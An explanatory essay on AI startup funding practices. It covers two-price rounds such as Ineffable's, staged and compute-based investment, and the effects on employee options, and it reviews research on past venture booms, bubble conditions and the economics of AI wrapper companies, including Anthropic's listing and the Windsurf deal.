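Forbes reported on June 25, 2026, citing company filings, that the round came in two parts. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. Around a month later, Lightspeed, Index Ventures, DST Global and, again, Sequoia invested $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. Huxiu's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026) is a Chinese translation of the Forbes article.

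Forbes describes this as a price difference of more than 70 times, which is the ratio of the two pre-money valuations. The share price rose less, by about 61 times if the company issued no other shares in between, because the $4 billion valuation also covers the shares sold in the first part.

Sequoia's split is not public. In a hypothetical example, an investor puts $10 million into the first part and $100 million into the second.

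| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $55 million | $4 billion |
| Total raised | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $66 million | $5.1 billion |
| This investor pays | $10 million | $100 million |
| Share of the company bought | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| Share after both parts | 11.9% | 2.0% |

The investor ends up with about 13.8% of the company for $110 million. This implies an average valuation of roughly $795 million, compared with the announced $5.1 billion. An investor who put the whole $110 million into the second part would own 2.2%.

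A person familiar with the deal told Forbes that most of Sequoia's money went in at the higher price. That may well be true and still be misleading. In the hypothetical example, the investor put in 91% of its money at the higher price but got 86% of its shares at the lower one.

Investors paid a total of $1.111 billion for about 34.6% of Ineffable, which values the whole company at an average of $3.2 billion. This blended valuation is a better guide than the announced one to what investors thought the company was worth, but startups seldom publish it.

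### How common is it?

Several other AI startups have sold shares at two prices within days or weeks. *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* (Sriram, 2026) describes Starcloud, which plans to build data centres in space. *This Controversial Fundraising Hack Is Booming* (Sherry, 2026) describes Serval, which sells AI agents for IT departments. The figures for Aaru come from Gizmodo's *Report Details the Sketchy Technique Allegedly Inflating Valuations of AI Companies*. The figures for Baseten, which rents out computing for AI products, come from the Forbes article.

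| Company | Lower valuation | Higher valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | $250 million | $1.1 billion |
| Serval | under $400 million | $1 billion |
| Aaru | $450 million | $1 billion |
| Baseten | $11 billion | $13 billion |

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Carta recorded only 20 such deals over the six to twelve months before early 2026, out of thousands of rounds. But the investor Weston Moyer told Sriram that they made up about 25% of the deals he had seen in recent months, and six other early-stage investors gave similar estimates. The practice was spreading quickly, which explains some of the difference. Investors like Moyer also probably see a disproportionate number of fashionable companies, so 25% is unlikely to hold for startups in general.

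A higher second price can be legitimate. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a lawyer who works on such deals, gives the example of a startup that signs a major partnership or releases a successful product between the two parts. This is easier to believe when the parts are two months apart than when they are days apart. It may also be worth selling shares to a famous lead investor at a discount, because its name attracts employees and other investors.

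### "Everyone pretends"

In June 2026 Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI-training company Mercor, wrote on X that in six months he had seen half a dozen rounds in which Sequoia invested in two parts at different valuations, and that "everyone pretends they only did the higher valuation". He said founders misrepresented the price to employees and then used it to win over smaller investors. He later said other top firms did the same.

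Sequoia partner Shaun Maguire called the criticism unfair. He said it had happened about five times in his seven years at the firm, and that other investors had chosen to pay several times what Sequoia was willing to pay.

Maguire's answer explains the higher price but doesn't address Foody's main complaint, which is secrecy. If companies announced both prices, nobody would have much to object to. Starcloud's press release mentioned deep in the text that the round had two parts but left out the $250 million valuation, so a reader would naturally have concluded that Benchmark, which led the first part, had valued the company at $1.1 billion.

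The later investors are professionals and can ask what the first ones paid. Some missed OpenAI and Anthropic and would rather overpay than miss the next one. Others may hope to resell their shares at a higher price while demand lasts. A high announced valuation may also hurt other startups in the same category. Chris Douvos, who invests in venture funds, told the Wall Street Journal that the aim is to "anoint a winner and suck all the air out of the room". Among ten similar startups, the one announced at a billion-dollar valuation looks like the safest choice for employees, customers and the next investor, even if its lead investor bought shares at less than half that valuation.

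The lead investor's record also improves, because many venture funds value their holdings at the price of the latest round when they report to limited partners. The hypothetical investor in Ineffable could report a stake worth $706 million, 6.4 times its cost, without the company having done anything.

### What it does to employees' options

Startups pay staff partly in options, which give them the right to buy common shares later at a fixed strike price. An option is worth exercising only if the share price ends up above the strike price. In the United States, startups normally set the strike price using an independent appraisal of the common shares, so it is usually well below the headline price investors pay for the newest preferred shares. But a higher headline price tends to raise the appraisal, and therefore the strike price of new options.

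Suppose a startup sells preferred shares at $1 and, weeks later, at $4. An appraiser values common shares at 35% of the newest preferred price, which one valuation firm told Gornall and Strebulaev was the average. Someone hired before the second sale gets options with a strike price of 35 cents, and someone hired after it gets options at $1.40. If the common shares are eventually worth $3, the first employee makes $2.65 on each option and the second makes $1.60. If they are worth $1.20, the first makes 85 cents and the second makes nothing.

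The later employee may also get fewer options. An employer that offers "$400,000 of stock" at the $4 headline price grants 100,000 options. At a blended price of $2, it would have granted 200,000. Jaya Gupta of Foundation Capital told Forbes that such employees take more risk for less of the gain, and that most don't realise it until the company is sold or fails to sell.

Employees can misjudge the value of their options even when all the shares in a round sell at one price. Around the time Square raised money at $15.46 a share, many of its new options had a strike price of $9.11. An employee who subtracted the strike price from the round price would value each option at $6.35, but Gornall and Strebulaev valued it at $2.85. When Square went public at $9 a share, exercising an option would have lost 11 cents.

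Employees who already have cheap options can gain from a high valuation if the company lets them sell some shares. Founders also say that a high valuation attracts recruits. But Goldman and Garfinkle (2024) pointed out in *For AI startups, a billion-dollar dilemma* that it can also put recruits off, because those who join at a very high valuation have less room to profit. A candidate comparing two offers needs to know the total number of shares, the latest appraisal, and both prices if there were two.

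### Money that arrives later, or as computing

The announced size of a round can mislead as well. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, mostly from the Japanese group SoftBank. SoftBank's notice set out a first payment of $10 billion in April and another $30 billion at the end of the year. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its business by then. OpenAI did restructure, and SoftBank paid in full, but for most of 2025 $30 billion of the announced money was still unpaid, and $20 billion of that depended on the restructuring.

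Paying out a round in stages protects investors as separate rounds do. It also leaves the company with less cash than the announced total, so a rival or an employee who relies on that figure may overestimate how long the company can last.

Some investors provide part of their investment as computing instead of cash. Semafor, a news site, reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had agreed to invest that January. It also reported that a significant part of the investment would come as computing on Microsoft's cloud. In a 2025 staff report on the big cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the AI companies had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

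A dollar of computing credit may be worth less than a dollar to an AI lab, even though the lab would have to buy computing anyway. Suppose a cloud company gives a lab $400 million of credit for 8% of its shares, which implies a valuation of $5 billion. If the lab could have bought the same computing elsewhere for $300 million, it has in effect sold the shares at a valuation of $3.75 billion.

Even an investor that pays cash may get some of it back. Forbes reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are thought to care less about price than venture funds do, because startups soon spend the investment on their chips and cloud services. When such a company buys in at the higher price in a round, that price partly reflects what it expects to sell to the startup.

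These arrangements also make funding totals harder to compare. Rothschild & Co lists Anthropic's largest round of early 2026 at $50 billion, while Crunchbase counted $65 billion. They may have differed in how they treated money promised earlier.

### Did earlier booms have the same practices?

Crypto startups openly sold the same tokens at two prices. With the usual presale discount, public buyers in an ICO paid about 1.4 times as much as presale buyers, a small gap compared with Ineffable's. Traders also quoted a token's "fully diluted" value, which is its price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. If 50 million of a billion tokens are trading at $2 each, the fully diluted value is $2 billion, but the tokens people can buy are worth $100 million.

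Dot-com companies also took payment in kind. CBS got its stake in the financial-news site MarketWatch largely in exchange for advertising and the use of the CBS name. Internet companies in the 1990s needed advertising and brand recognition about as much as AI labs need chips. Stock-market investors also valued all of an internet company's shares at the price of the small fraction that were trading.

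It is harder to find out whether dot-com startups sold shares at two prices in one round. *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate* (Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan, 2020) covers 17,242 American companies that first raised venture money between 1980 and 2006. The post-money valuation was missing for 76.3% of their rounds, and was more likely to be recorded if the company later went public. Because the data lack even one price for most rounds, they are unlikely to show whether a round had two. Gornall and Strebulaev's 48% doesn't help either, because their sample excludes companies that raised no venture round after 2004.

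## What became of startups funded in earlier booms?

Startups that raise their first money in a boom fail more often than those that raise it in quieter times. The usual explanation is that investors with too much money become careless and fund worse companies. Another possible explanation is that they fund riskier companies, which are less likely to succeed but worth more if they do. That could be a sensible choice for a venture fund that depends on a few huge winners for its returns.

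### Worse companies or riskier ones?

The value of the successful startups helps to tell these explanations apart. More startups should fail whether investors fund worse companies in a boom or riskier ones, but the successes should be worth more only if the companies are riskier. Suppose successful startups from quiet years are worth $200 million each when they list on the stock market. Those from a boom might then be worth $300 million each if investors funded riskier companies, but no more than $200 million if they funded worse ones.

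Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied 12,285 American startups that raised their first seed or Series A round between 1985 and 2004, following them until the end of 2010. They compared companies first funded in quarters when many startups got money with those first funded in quieter quarters.

| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
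| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |

Startups funded in busy quarters seem to have been riskier, not just worse. But they also differed from the others in other ways. For example, many went public when all technology shares were expensive.

To allow for such differences, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used a regression to estimate how a startup's chance of failure varied with the number of other startups first funded in the same quarter. They held constant the startup's industry, age, location, number of investors and first-round size, as well as the broad period in which it was funded. When the number of startups funded in a quarter was 10% higher, the chance of failure was about 1.4 percentage points higher. The chance of failure rose from 20% in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) to 35%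 in a fairly busy one (the 75th).

They then compared companies that listed in the same year, allowing for their revenue and the money they had raised. Those first funded in the busier quarter were worth $54 million more at listing. A larger group will contain more extreme successes by chance, so they also checked the median company and found the same pattern.

The dot-com boom accounts for much of the extra failure. Excluding startups funded from 1998 to 2000 cuts the effect of a busy quarter on failure by more than half, though the effect is still clear. The effect on value at listing hardly changes.

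A rough calculation suggests that whether the bigger successes made up for the extra failures depends heavily on whether investors could sell while share prices were high. By the simple averages, 100 startups funded in busy quarters produced ten listings worth $3.76 billion in total, while 100 funded in quiet quarters produced 13 worth $2.6 billion. But if the busy-quarter listings were each worth only $54 million more than the quiet-quarter average, they would total $2.54 billion, slightly less than the quiet group. The calculation leaves out acquisitions and mixes two kinds of comparison.

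### Does extra money change what investors fund?

A new technology such as the internet can attract investors and also be unusually risky. Startups funded in busy quarters would then be riskier even if the amount of money available had no influence on what investors chose. To separate the effect of the money from that of the technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed Gompers and Lerner's study of valuations and used the amount that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. That amount should have little to do with how risky new technologies are up to two years later.

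The effects on both failure and value at listing were larger when the analysis used only the part of venture activity that buyout fundraising predicted. Investors therefore seem to take more risk partly because money is abundant, and not only because there are more risky ideas to fund.

The change also appears within individual venture firms, which backed younger startups in busy quarters and shared each round with fewer other investors. This would make sense if they were less worried about financing risk, since a startup needs fewer well-funded backers when new ones are easy to find.

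Investors' experience made a large difference, though. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted investors as experienced if they had made at least five investments in the previous two years. In busy quarters, failures rose for both experienced and inexperienced investors, but only the experienced ones clearly got bigger successes in return. The inexperienced investors' results seem to fit the usual explanation of careless investing much better. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced investors made money from their riskier boom-time choices, but they lacked the data to calculate returns.

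### Does the result cover copycats?

In Mayor's *Radical innovation needs a ‘hot market.’ So now what?*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school, Rhodes-Kropf explains that investors in hot markets fund everything they would have funded before, "plus new, more radical things". A startup that copies existing ones, such as another online pet shop, is not radical. But the study did not measure how similar the startups were to each other, and a group of copycats can produce the same results as a group of radical startups.

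Suppose ten copycat startups compete for a market that only one can win. Nine will fail and the winner will be large. Ten unrelated startups, each with a 10% chance of becoming equally large, will also average one success and nine failures. But the unrelated group could produce three winners or none, while the copycats can't produce more than one. Averages over thousands of startups don't show this difference.

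Another difficulty is that the measure of activity counts startups across the whole venture market. A quarter in which investors funded 200 different ideas looks as busy as one in which they funded ten versions of each of 20 ideas.

Patents offer better evidence of novelty. Among companies that went public, those from busier quarters filed an average of 6.5 patents in the three years after their first funding, compared with 5.4 for those from quieter quarters. Other inventors also cited their patents more often, 8.4 times each over three years compared with 5.5. However, these figures exclude most unsuccessful copies, which never went public. Citations may also rise because more rivals are working on the same problem.

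The study therefore gives good reason not to treat a high failure rate as proof of carelessness, though it offers much less support for the idea that the copycat startups were worth funding.

Gompers and Lerner reached a less favorable conclusion about booms. They found that, up to 1992, venture money had about 15% less effect on patenting in the most overheated industries and years. By their simplest estimate, a dollar of venture money produced 13.6 times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research in normal times, and 11.5 times as many in overheated ones. Both figures are too high, because breakthroughs also attract venture money. Correcting for this lowers the average advantage to three or four times but widens the percentage gap between normal and overheated periods, so 15% may be too low.

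These findings may not conflict, because Gompers and Lerner measured patents per dollar and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured patents per company. The listed companies from busy quarters had raised $51 million on average before listing, compared with $32 million for the others. They produced about 1.3 early patents for every $10 million raised, compared with 1.7 for the others. The comparison is crude because some of the money arrived after the three years in which the patents were counted. But it shows how companies funded in a boom can average more patents each and still produce fewer per dollar.

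A 2021 study by Howell and co-authors, summarised by Janeway and colleagues, compared venture-backed companies with all other American patent holders. Venture-backed companies produce more than their share of the most-cited patents, and their lead grows in booms and shrinks in downturns. So even if investors use money less efficiently in a boom, the startups that survive a downturn do not seem to be only the most inventive ones.

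### Nearly half the dot-coms survived

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, studied internet startups that had sent business plans to one venture fund in the north-eastern United States. They excluded companies that never launched a website with something to sell. Of the remaining 788, 48% were still offering their service at the end of 2004, either independently or under a new owner. Pets.com and other famous failures give the impression that almost no internet startups survived the crash.

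Most of them were nothing like Pets.com. Only 14% had received venture capital, and 59% had raised no outside private investment at all. Goldfarb and colleagues compared their rate of closure with rates in older industries when those were new:

| Industry | Period | Companies leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet startups | 2000–2004 | 14% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, during the shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
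| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres, during the shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 6% |

Internet startups failed at an ordinary rate for a young industry, even though the period includes the worst of the crash. This comparison may undercount internet failures, because a website costs very little to keep running without customers, while a television maker in the same position soon has to close its factory. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting sites that nobody had updated for years as closed. They also counted acquired companies as survivors, which not all the older studies did, but this affected only 57 companies.

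A startup could survive without making money for its investors. The sample includes 138 startups that had raised at least $3 million each, $2.92 billion in total. Half had closed, 17 had listed or been sold, and 52 were still private. Investors lost 44.5% a year on the closed, listed and sold companies combined. If all 52 private companies had later sold for as much as the average successful one, the overall return would have been 11.1% a year. That assumption seems very optimistic, given how the private companies were doing by then.

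Startups with venture capital were also not measurably more likely to survive than those without it, even though they had more cash and venture firms try to choose the best companies. Goldfarb and colleagues think the "get big fast" strategy cancelled out these advantages. A startup that raised $20 million to dominate a market had to spend it quickly, while one with no investors could stay small until it found customers.

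### Were there too many startups or too few?

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude from the number of surviving startups that too few companies may have entered the internet business. If everyone believes that only the biggest company can win, one startup with a lot of money will scare off smaller ones, even in a market with room for dozens. The companies that do enter then face less competition, which would help explain why so many survived.

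Webvan, a grocery-delivery company, spent about $1 billion expanding into many cities and failed. Without the belief in getting big fast, many small companies might have tried different ways of delivering groceries in different places. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, which concentrated on New York and worked on its supply chain before trying to expand. FreshDirect's success shows that Webvan's failure had not settled whether grocery delivery could work, though one company doesn't prove that caution was better in general.

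This argument concerns how money was spread across the internet as a whole, so it can hold even though there were nine internet pet-food suppliers. The same investment could have paid for more, smaller startups testing different ideas, instead of a few expensive contests in fashionable categories. On this view, similar companies would be less of a problem if each one were small enough that its failure lost little money.

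The evidence for the argument is thin. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the high survival rate is its only direct support, and it is hard to count companies that people decided not to start. Cheap websites could explain the survival rate just as well.

### What the funds earned

Returns on dot-com startups depended heavily on when a fund invested. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Hendershott's 2004 study of more than 435 internet companies that received venture capital between 1995 and 2000. Each dollar invested in them was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, after the crash. Nearly all the gain came from a handful of companies backed between 1995 and 1997.

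Venture funds that started at the height of the dot-com boom did badly. In 2012, the median fund started in each year from 1998 to 2001 was showing a loss (Primack, 2012, *Returns for brand-name VC funds*). *Private Equity Performance* (Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, 2014), a broader study of nearly 1,400 American venture and buyout funds, found that venture funds did better than listed shares in the 1990s and worse in the 2000s.

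A venture fund's early results can exaggerate its losses. Funds often show losses at first because they pay fees from the beginning, while their best companies take years to grow. Fortune's *Most venture capital funds lose money* (2011) reported that the typical fund of the previous decade had lost money, but AngelList's *Fund benchmarks* (2026) implies that 2000 was the last year in which the typical new fund went on to lose money. If so, typical funds started after 2000 eventually recovered, including many that showed losses in 2011. A loss eleven years after the start, as Primack reported for funds from 2001, is more worrying but may still not be final.

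New venture firms had particular trouble in booms. In *Venture Capital and the Market for Talent during Booms and Busts*, Yung (2017) studied 1,071 funds started between 1980 and 2004. Yung counted a year as hot if more venture funds were active than the average for the previous four years. The data company Preqin had ranked each fund against others of a similar age, industry and region, so about a quarter of any ordinary group of funds should fall in the worst quarter.

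| Type of fund | In the best quarter | In the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| New firm, hot year | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| Established firm, hot year | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| New firm, quiet year | 28.5% | 23.2% |
| Established firm, quiet year | 24.9% | 18.3% |

New venture firms that started in quiet years were the most likely of all to rank in the top quarter, so new firms were not bad in general. Yung argues that a boom makes it worthwhile for less able people to become venture investors or start companies. In a quiet year, raising a first fund is so hard that mostly good investors manage it.

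The rankings compare each fund with others from about the same time, so they don't show how much money anyone made or lost. Preqin may also be missing some poorly performing funds. But the pattern agrees with what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, who used different data, found about inexperienced investors. A limited partner that first invests in venture capital late in a boom therefore faces high prices, and the best established firms may already have all the money they want, leaving only the new ones.

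### How a bust reaches sound companies

A crash in one industry can make it harder for startups in another to raise money if they share investors. In *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, Townsend (2015) studied startups outside information technology, such as biotechnology companies. After the dot-com crash, the chance of raising another round fell significantly more for those whose venture investors had also backed internet companies than for similar startups whose investors had not.

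To check whether investors with many internet companies had also chosen weaker biotechnology companies, Townsend compared investors in the same startup. If a startup's heart valves were no good, for example, all its investors should refuse to invest again, however much they had put into internet companies. Townsend found that investors with more internet companies were significantly less likely to join the same startup's next round, so the difference must come from the investors' own troubles and not the quality of the startup.

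When an existing backer drops out, the heart-valve company may lose more than that backer's money. An outside investor considering the company will probably ask why the backer left, and may not believe the answer.

An investor may hold back because it needs its remaining cash to rescue its internet companies, because its partners are too busy with those companies to look after anything else, or because it doubts that it can raise another fund. According to Janeway and colleagues, the 2021 study by Howell and co-authors found that venture investors in downturns favour startups that will soon cover their own costs, or save their money for companies they have already backed. Both practices make it harder for a new company that needs years of research to raise money.

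The institutions that supply the money can make a downturn worse because they know less than the venture firms. In a model by Goldfarb and colleagues, venture firms discover fairly early that large, fast-growing startups are failing, and want to switch to smaller ones. The institutions see the losses but not the change in strategy, so they withdraw from good and bad investments alike, turning what could have been a correction into a crash.

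The timing of the dot-com bust fits this account fairly well. The average internet round almost quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000, then shrank to its old size by mid-2002. New commitments to internet-focused venture funds fell further, dropping 98% from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Institutions may also have judged, reasonably, that venture firms already had more money than they could use.

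### The correction of 2022 to 2024

Venture investing boomed again in 2020 and 2021, then fell much less sharply than it had after 2000. American venture investment dropped by 30% from 2022 to 2023, according to PitchBook-NVCA figures, though this leaves out the start of the decline from the 2021 peak. After 2000, venture investment fell by roughly three-quarters in two years.

Funding recovered in 2024, but more than 90% of the increase went to AI startups. Startups in other fields still raised 35% less than in 2022.

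Returns followed a similar course. The American venture index of Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser to institutions, lost value in both 2022 and 2023 and then gained 6.2% in 2024, according to the firm's *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary* (2025). The next edition describes 2025 as a strong year for venture capital. These returns depend largely on venture firms' estimates of what their unsold companies are worth. Such estimates usually lag behind the stock market, so the index may have recorded some of the losses late.

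The correction hurt funds differently depending on when they had started. AngelList, a platform for venture funds, reports that at the peak in early 2022 its median 2017 fund was worth nearly four times what investors had paid in. That fund has since lost about a quarter of its peak value, but its investors are still well ahead. Funds that started in 2021 had bought many of their companies at boom prices and had no earlier gains to offset their losses.

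AngelList had warned that 2021 might be the first year since 2000 in which the typical new fund went on to lose money. By mid-2026, the median 2021 fund on its platform had recovered to 1.12 times the money investors paid in, a 12% gain after five years, probably most of it still on paper.

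## Does AI show the signs of earlier bubbles?

Nobody can confirm a bubble until prices collapse, but researchers can look for conditions that preceded earlier collapses. They also need to check how often those conditions occurred without a collapse, which studies of bubbles alone don't do. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare such studies to finding that every champion racehorse ate oats, which doesn't help a trainer if the horses that came last ate oats too.

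### Fifty-eight inventions

Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major inventions from 1850 to 1970, only some of which set off a boom and bust in share prices. They read old newspapers to learn what people had expected of each invention, and worked out who could have bought shares in it. They then tested their theory on 30 later technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery.

They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

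- Nobody knows how the technology will make money, or for whom. In the early 1920s the profits from radio might have come from broadcasting, from selling radio sets or from making transmitters, and investors could find reasons to buy all three.
- The public can buy shares in specialised companies, known as pure plays, whose fortunes depend on the technology. Tesla is closer to a pure play on electric cars than General Motors is.
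- A story brings investors' beliefs into line, often after a dramatic event. A wave of 127 airline and aircraft listings followed Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic. The laser had no such event, and no boom.
- Many of the buyers are inexperienced.

Whether a new technology sets off a bubble can depend on how easily people can trade shares in it, as electric lighting shows. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and its offshoots, and most of them kept their shares, which were hard to sell anyway. In London, where the stock exchange listed small companies and traders had up to two weeks to pay for shares, the same lighting system set off a bubble in 1882. In mid-May, the company with Brush's British business lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

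AI startups have mostly raised money from a fairly small group of professional investors who can't sell their stakes quickly. Dot-com companies and crypto projects raised money from the public much sooner.

The test has two weaknesses. First, Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if novices poured in and a recognisable story went with it, so their definition already contains two of the four conditions. They need some such criteria because prices alone can't separate foolish bets from reasonable ones that went wrong. Shares in the radio company RCA rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in 1929 and fell to $15 in 1932, and Goldfarb and Kirsch note that both kinds of bet would look the same in hindsight. Second, they stress that the conditions only change the odds, so a bubble can fail to form even when all four are present.

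### AI beside the dot-com and crypto booms

| Condition | Dot-com | Crypto | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about who will profit | High | High | High, though less so for leading chip makers |
| Pure plays the public can buy | Hundreds of listed companies | Thousands of tokens | Few, but now including Anthropic |
| Shared story | Get big fast | Blockchains will replace middlemen | AI will do much of the world's paid work |
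| Inexperienced investors | Many, including venture investors | Many, buying tokens directly | Some, with little sign of a popular craze |

AI easily meets the condition of uncertainty. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, quotes Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald on the "many unknowns surrounding moats [lasting advantages over competitors], size of market and more besides". In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a conversation between three economists, Jason Furman gives a reason to doubt that AI companies have moats. He says a customer who finds Claude too expensive can ask it how to move to ChatGPT and get a file to take along.

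The AI boom also has plenty of stories about huge future sales. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which had begun to present itself as an AI company as well as a rocket maker, predicted that its AI sales could eventually reach $26.5 trillion, more than China's annual economic output.

The supply of pure-play AI stocks has changed the most. In The Information's *AI Could Be a Money Pit for Individual Investors*, a guest writer described Anthropic and OpenAI as two of the rare pure plays, though neither had listed yet. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI may follow next year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

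The evidence on novice investors is mixed. In the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely as Merrill Lynch's to trade with borrowed money. Venture investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

For AI, the best figures come from Anthropic's listing, which set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Individuals traded about $772 million of the shares on the first day (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). That was the most for any debut since such records began in 2012, but the listing was also the largest ever, and the sum was less than 1% of what the company raised.

 

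Only 0.2% of the customers who manage their own investments at Vanguard, a large fund company, bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading, compared with 0.5% for SpaceX in June. The median buyer spent about $1,950, or 1.1% of their portfolio, though 2.2% of buyers put in more than half of theirs. Vanguard attracts cautious savers, so these figures probably understate enthusiasm elsewhere. Still, they fit Paul Krugman's impression. He remembers bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s and sees nothing like it now.

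Many more people will own Anthropic shares because their index funds buy them, not because they believe a story about the company. Reuters cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year, presumably meaning those available to trade. Savers in these funds will still lose money if the price falls.

None of this directly concerns venture funding, since the public can't buy shares in a neolab or a small wrapper company. The number of new venture firms matters more for these startups, and such firms did worst in earlier hot markets.

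### Real sales, for some

The clearest difference from the dot-com boom is revenue. The online toy shop eToys had sales of $30 million in 1999 and was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, about 257 times its 1999 sales. It closed in March 2001, after its shares had fallen from $86 to 9 cents. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. It had an operating loss of $567 million.

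After the listing, Reuters put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the past year. That ratio looks worse than it is because sales are growing fast. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in $68 billion in a year, and the $1.2 trillion market value that Reuters calculated is about 18 times that. If Anthropic kept a quarter of the $68 billion as profit, investors would be paying about 70 times its earnings, so they must expect much more growth.

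A fund that owns a wrapper has no share in these sales, and some of them are the wrapper's costs. If customers pay a coding startup $100 and the startup pays Anthropic $60 to use its model, the two companies' combined revenue is $160, although customers spent only $100.

The startup might also charge $100 for work that costs it $130 in fees to Anthropic, and cover the difference with venture money. Investors would in effect have paid $30 of Anthropic's $130 in sales. If the funding stopped, Anthropic would lose that part of its revenue. Similarly, Yahoo sold a lot of advertising to other internet companies and lost that business when they ran out of cash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists this kind of circular demand among the risks in AI.

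### What squeezes the imitators

Wrappers compete with the companies that supply their models, and those companies can undercut them on price. Suppose a model company charges outside developers $10 for work that costs it $4 in computing. It can charge $9 for a finished product that does the same work and still make a profit, but a wrapper that matched that price would lose money on every sale. The supplier can also add the feature to a subscription that customers already have, at no extra charge.

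Model companies can't build everything, though. A startup that handles insurance claims for dentists may survive because it has protections that a general-purpose writing assistant lacks: a market too small to interest a model company, or connections to insurers' systems that took years to set up.

Falling model prices cut a wrapper's costs, but they also put pressure on what it can charge, because its rivals get the cheaper models too. Defenders of wrappers argue that cheaper models will raise margins, which is true if wrappers can keep charging the same price. The figures below are for one customer of an invented wrapper.

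| | At first | Model price falls by 75% | Rivals then cut their prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays per month | $20 | $20 | $8 |
| Wrapper pays for the model | $12 | $3 | $3 |
| Gross profit | $8 | $17 | $5 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 85% | 62.5% |

The margin ends up well above where it started, as the defenders argue. But the wrapper now earns $5 from each customer instead of $8, so it needs 60% more customers to make the same gross profit. Lower prices may attract more customers. Customers may also start giving the product longer and harder jobs, which would use up part of the saving.

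Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A wrapper can switch to one and stop paying a competitor for its model, but the wrapper's customers can also use the open model directly. Landymore reports that many businesses have capped their spending on AI tools or begun mixing in cheaper Chinese models, after one company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month. Furman compares the newest models to cars that can go 1,000 miles an hour, which racing drivers want but most other people don't need.

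Whether a wrapper can resist all this depends largely on how many customers stay. Startups often announce annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve and doesn't measure retention. Suppose two startups each sold $1 million last month, so both announce $12 million. One keeps 95% of its revenue from existing customers each month and the other keeps 85%. If neither won any new customers, after a year the first would sell about $540,000 a month and the second about $142,000.

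Private companies seldom publish such numbers, but some came out about Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Cognition, which was buying Windsurf, said the company had annualised revenue of $82 million in July 2025. Windsurf's investors did very well, although the technology news site TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that the company's gross margin had been deeply negative, meaning the product cost more to run than customers paid for it.

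### Who got paid for Windsurf

OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. On July 11, 2025, Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers, and licensing the company's technology. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for the deal and received no shares in Windsurf. Three days later, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its product, brand and remaining staff, for a reported $250 million.

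According to TechCrunch, Google's money was split about evenly:

| Group | What it reportedly received |
|---|---|
| Investors, who had put in about $243 million | About $1.2 billion |
| About 40 people who moved to Google | About $1.2 billion in pay, or $30 million each on average |
| Staff who stayed behind | Nothing from Google for many recent hires, then a share of the sale to Cognition |

Half of the $2.4 billion went to the people Google wanted to hire. In an ordinary sale, all of it would have gone to the shareholders, including employees with vested shares. Cognition said all the remaining employees would benefit financially from its purchase, and it waived the minimum time they had to work before earning shares. Without that second buyer, they would have been left at a company that had lost its leaders and was probably losing money on every customer.

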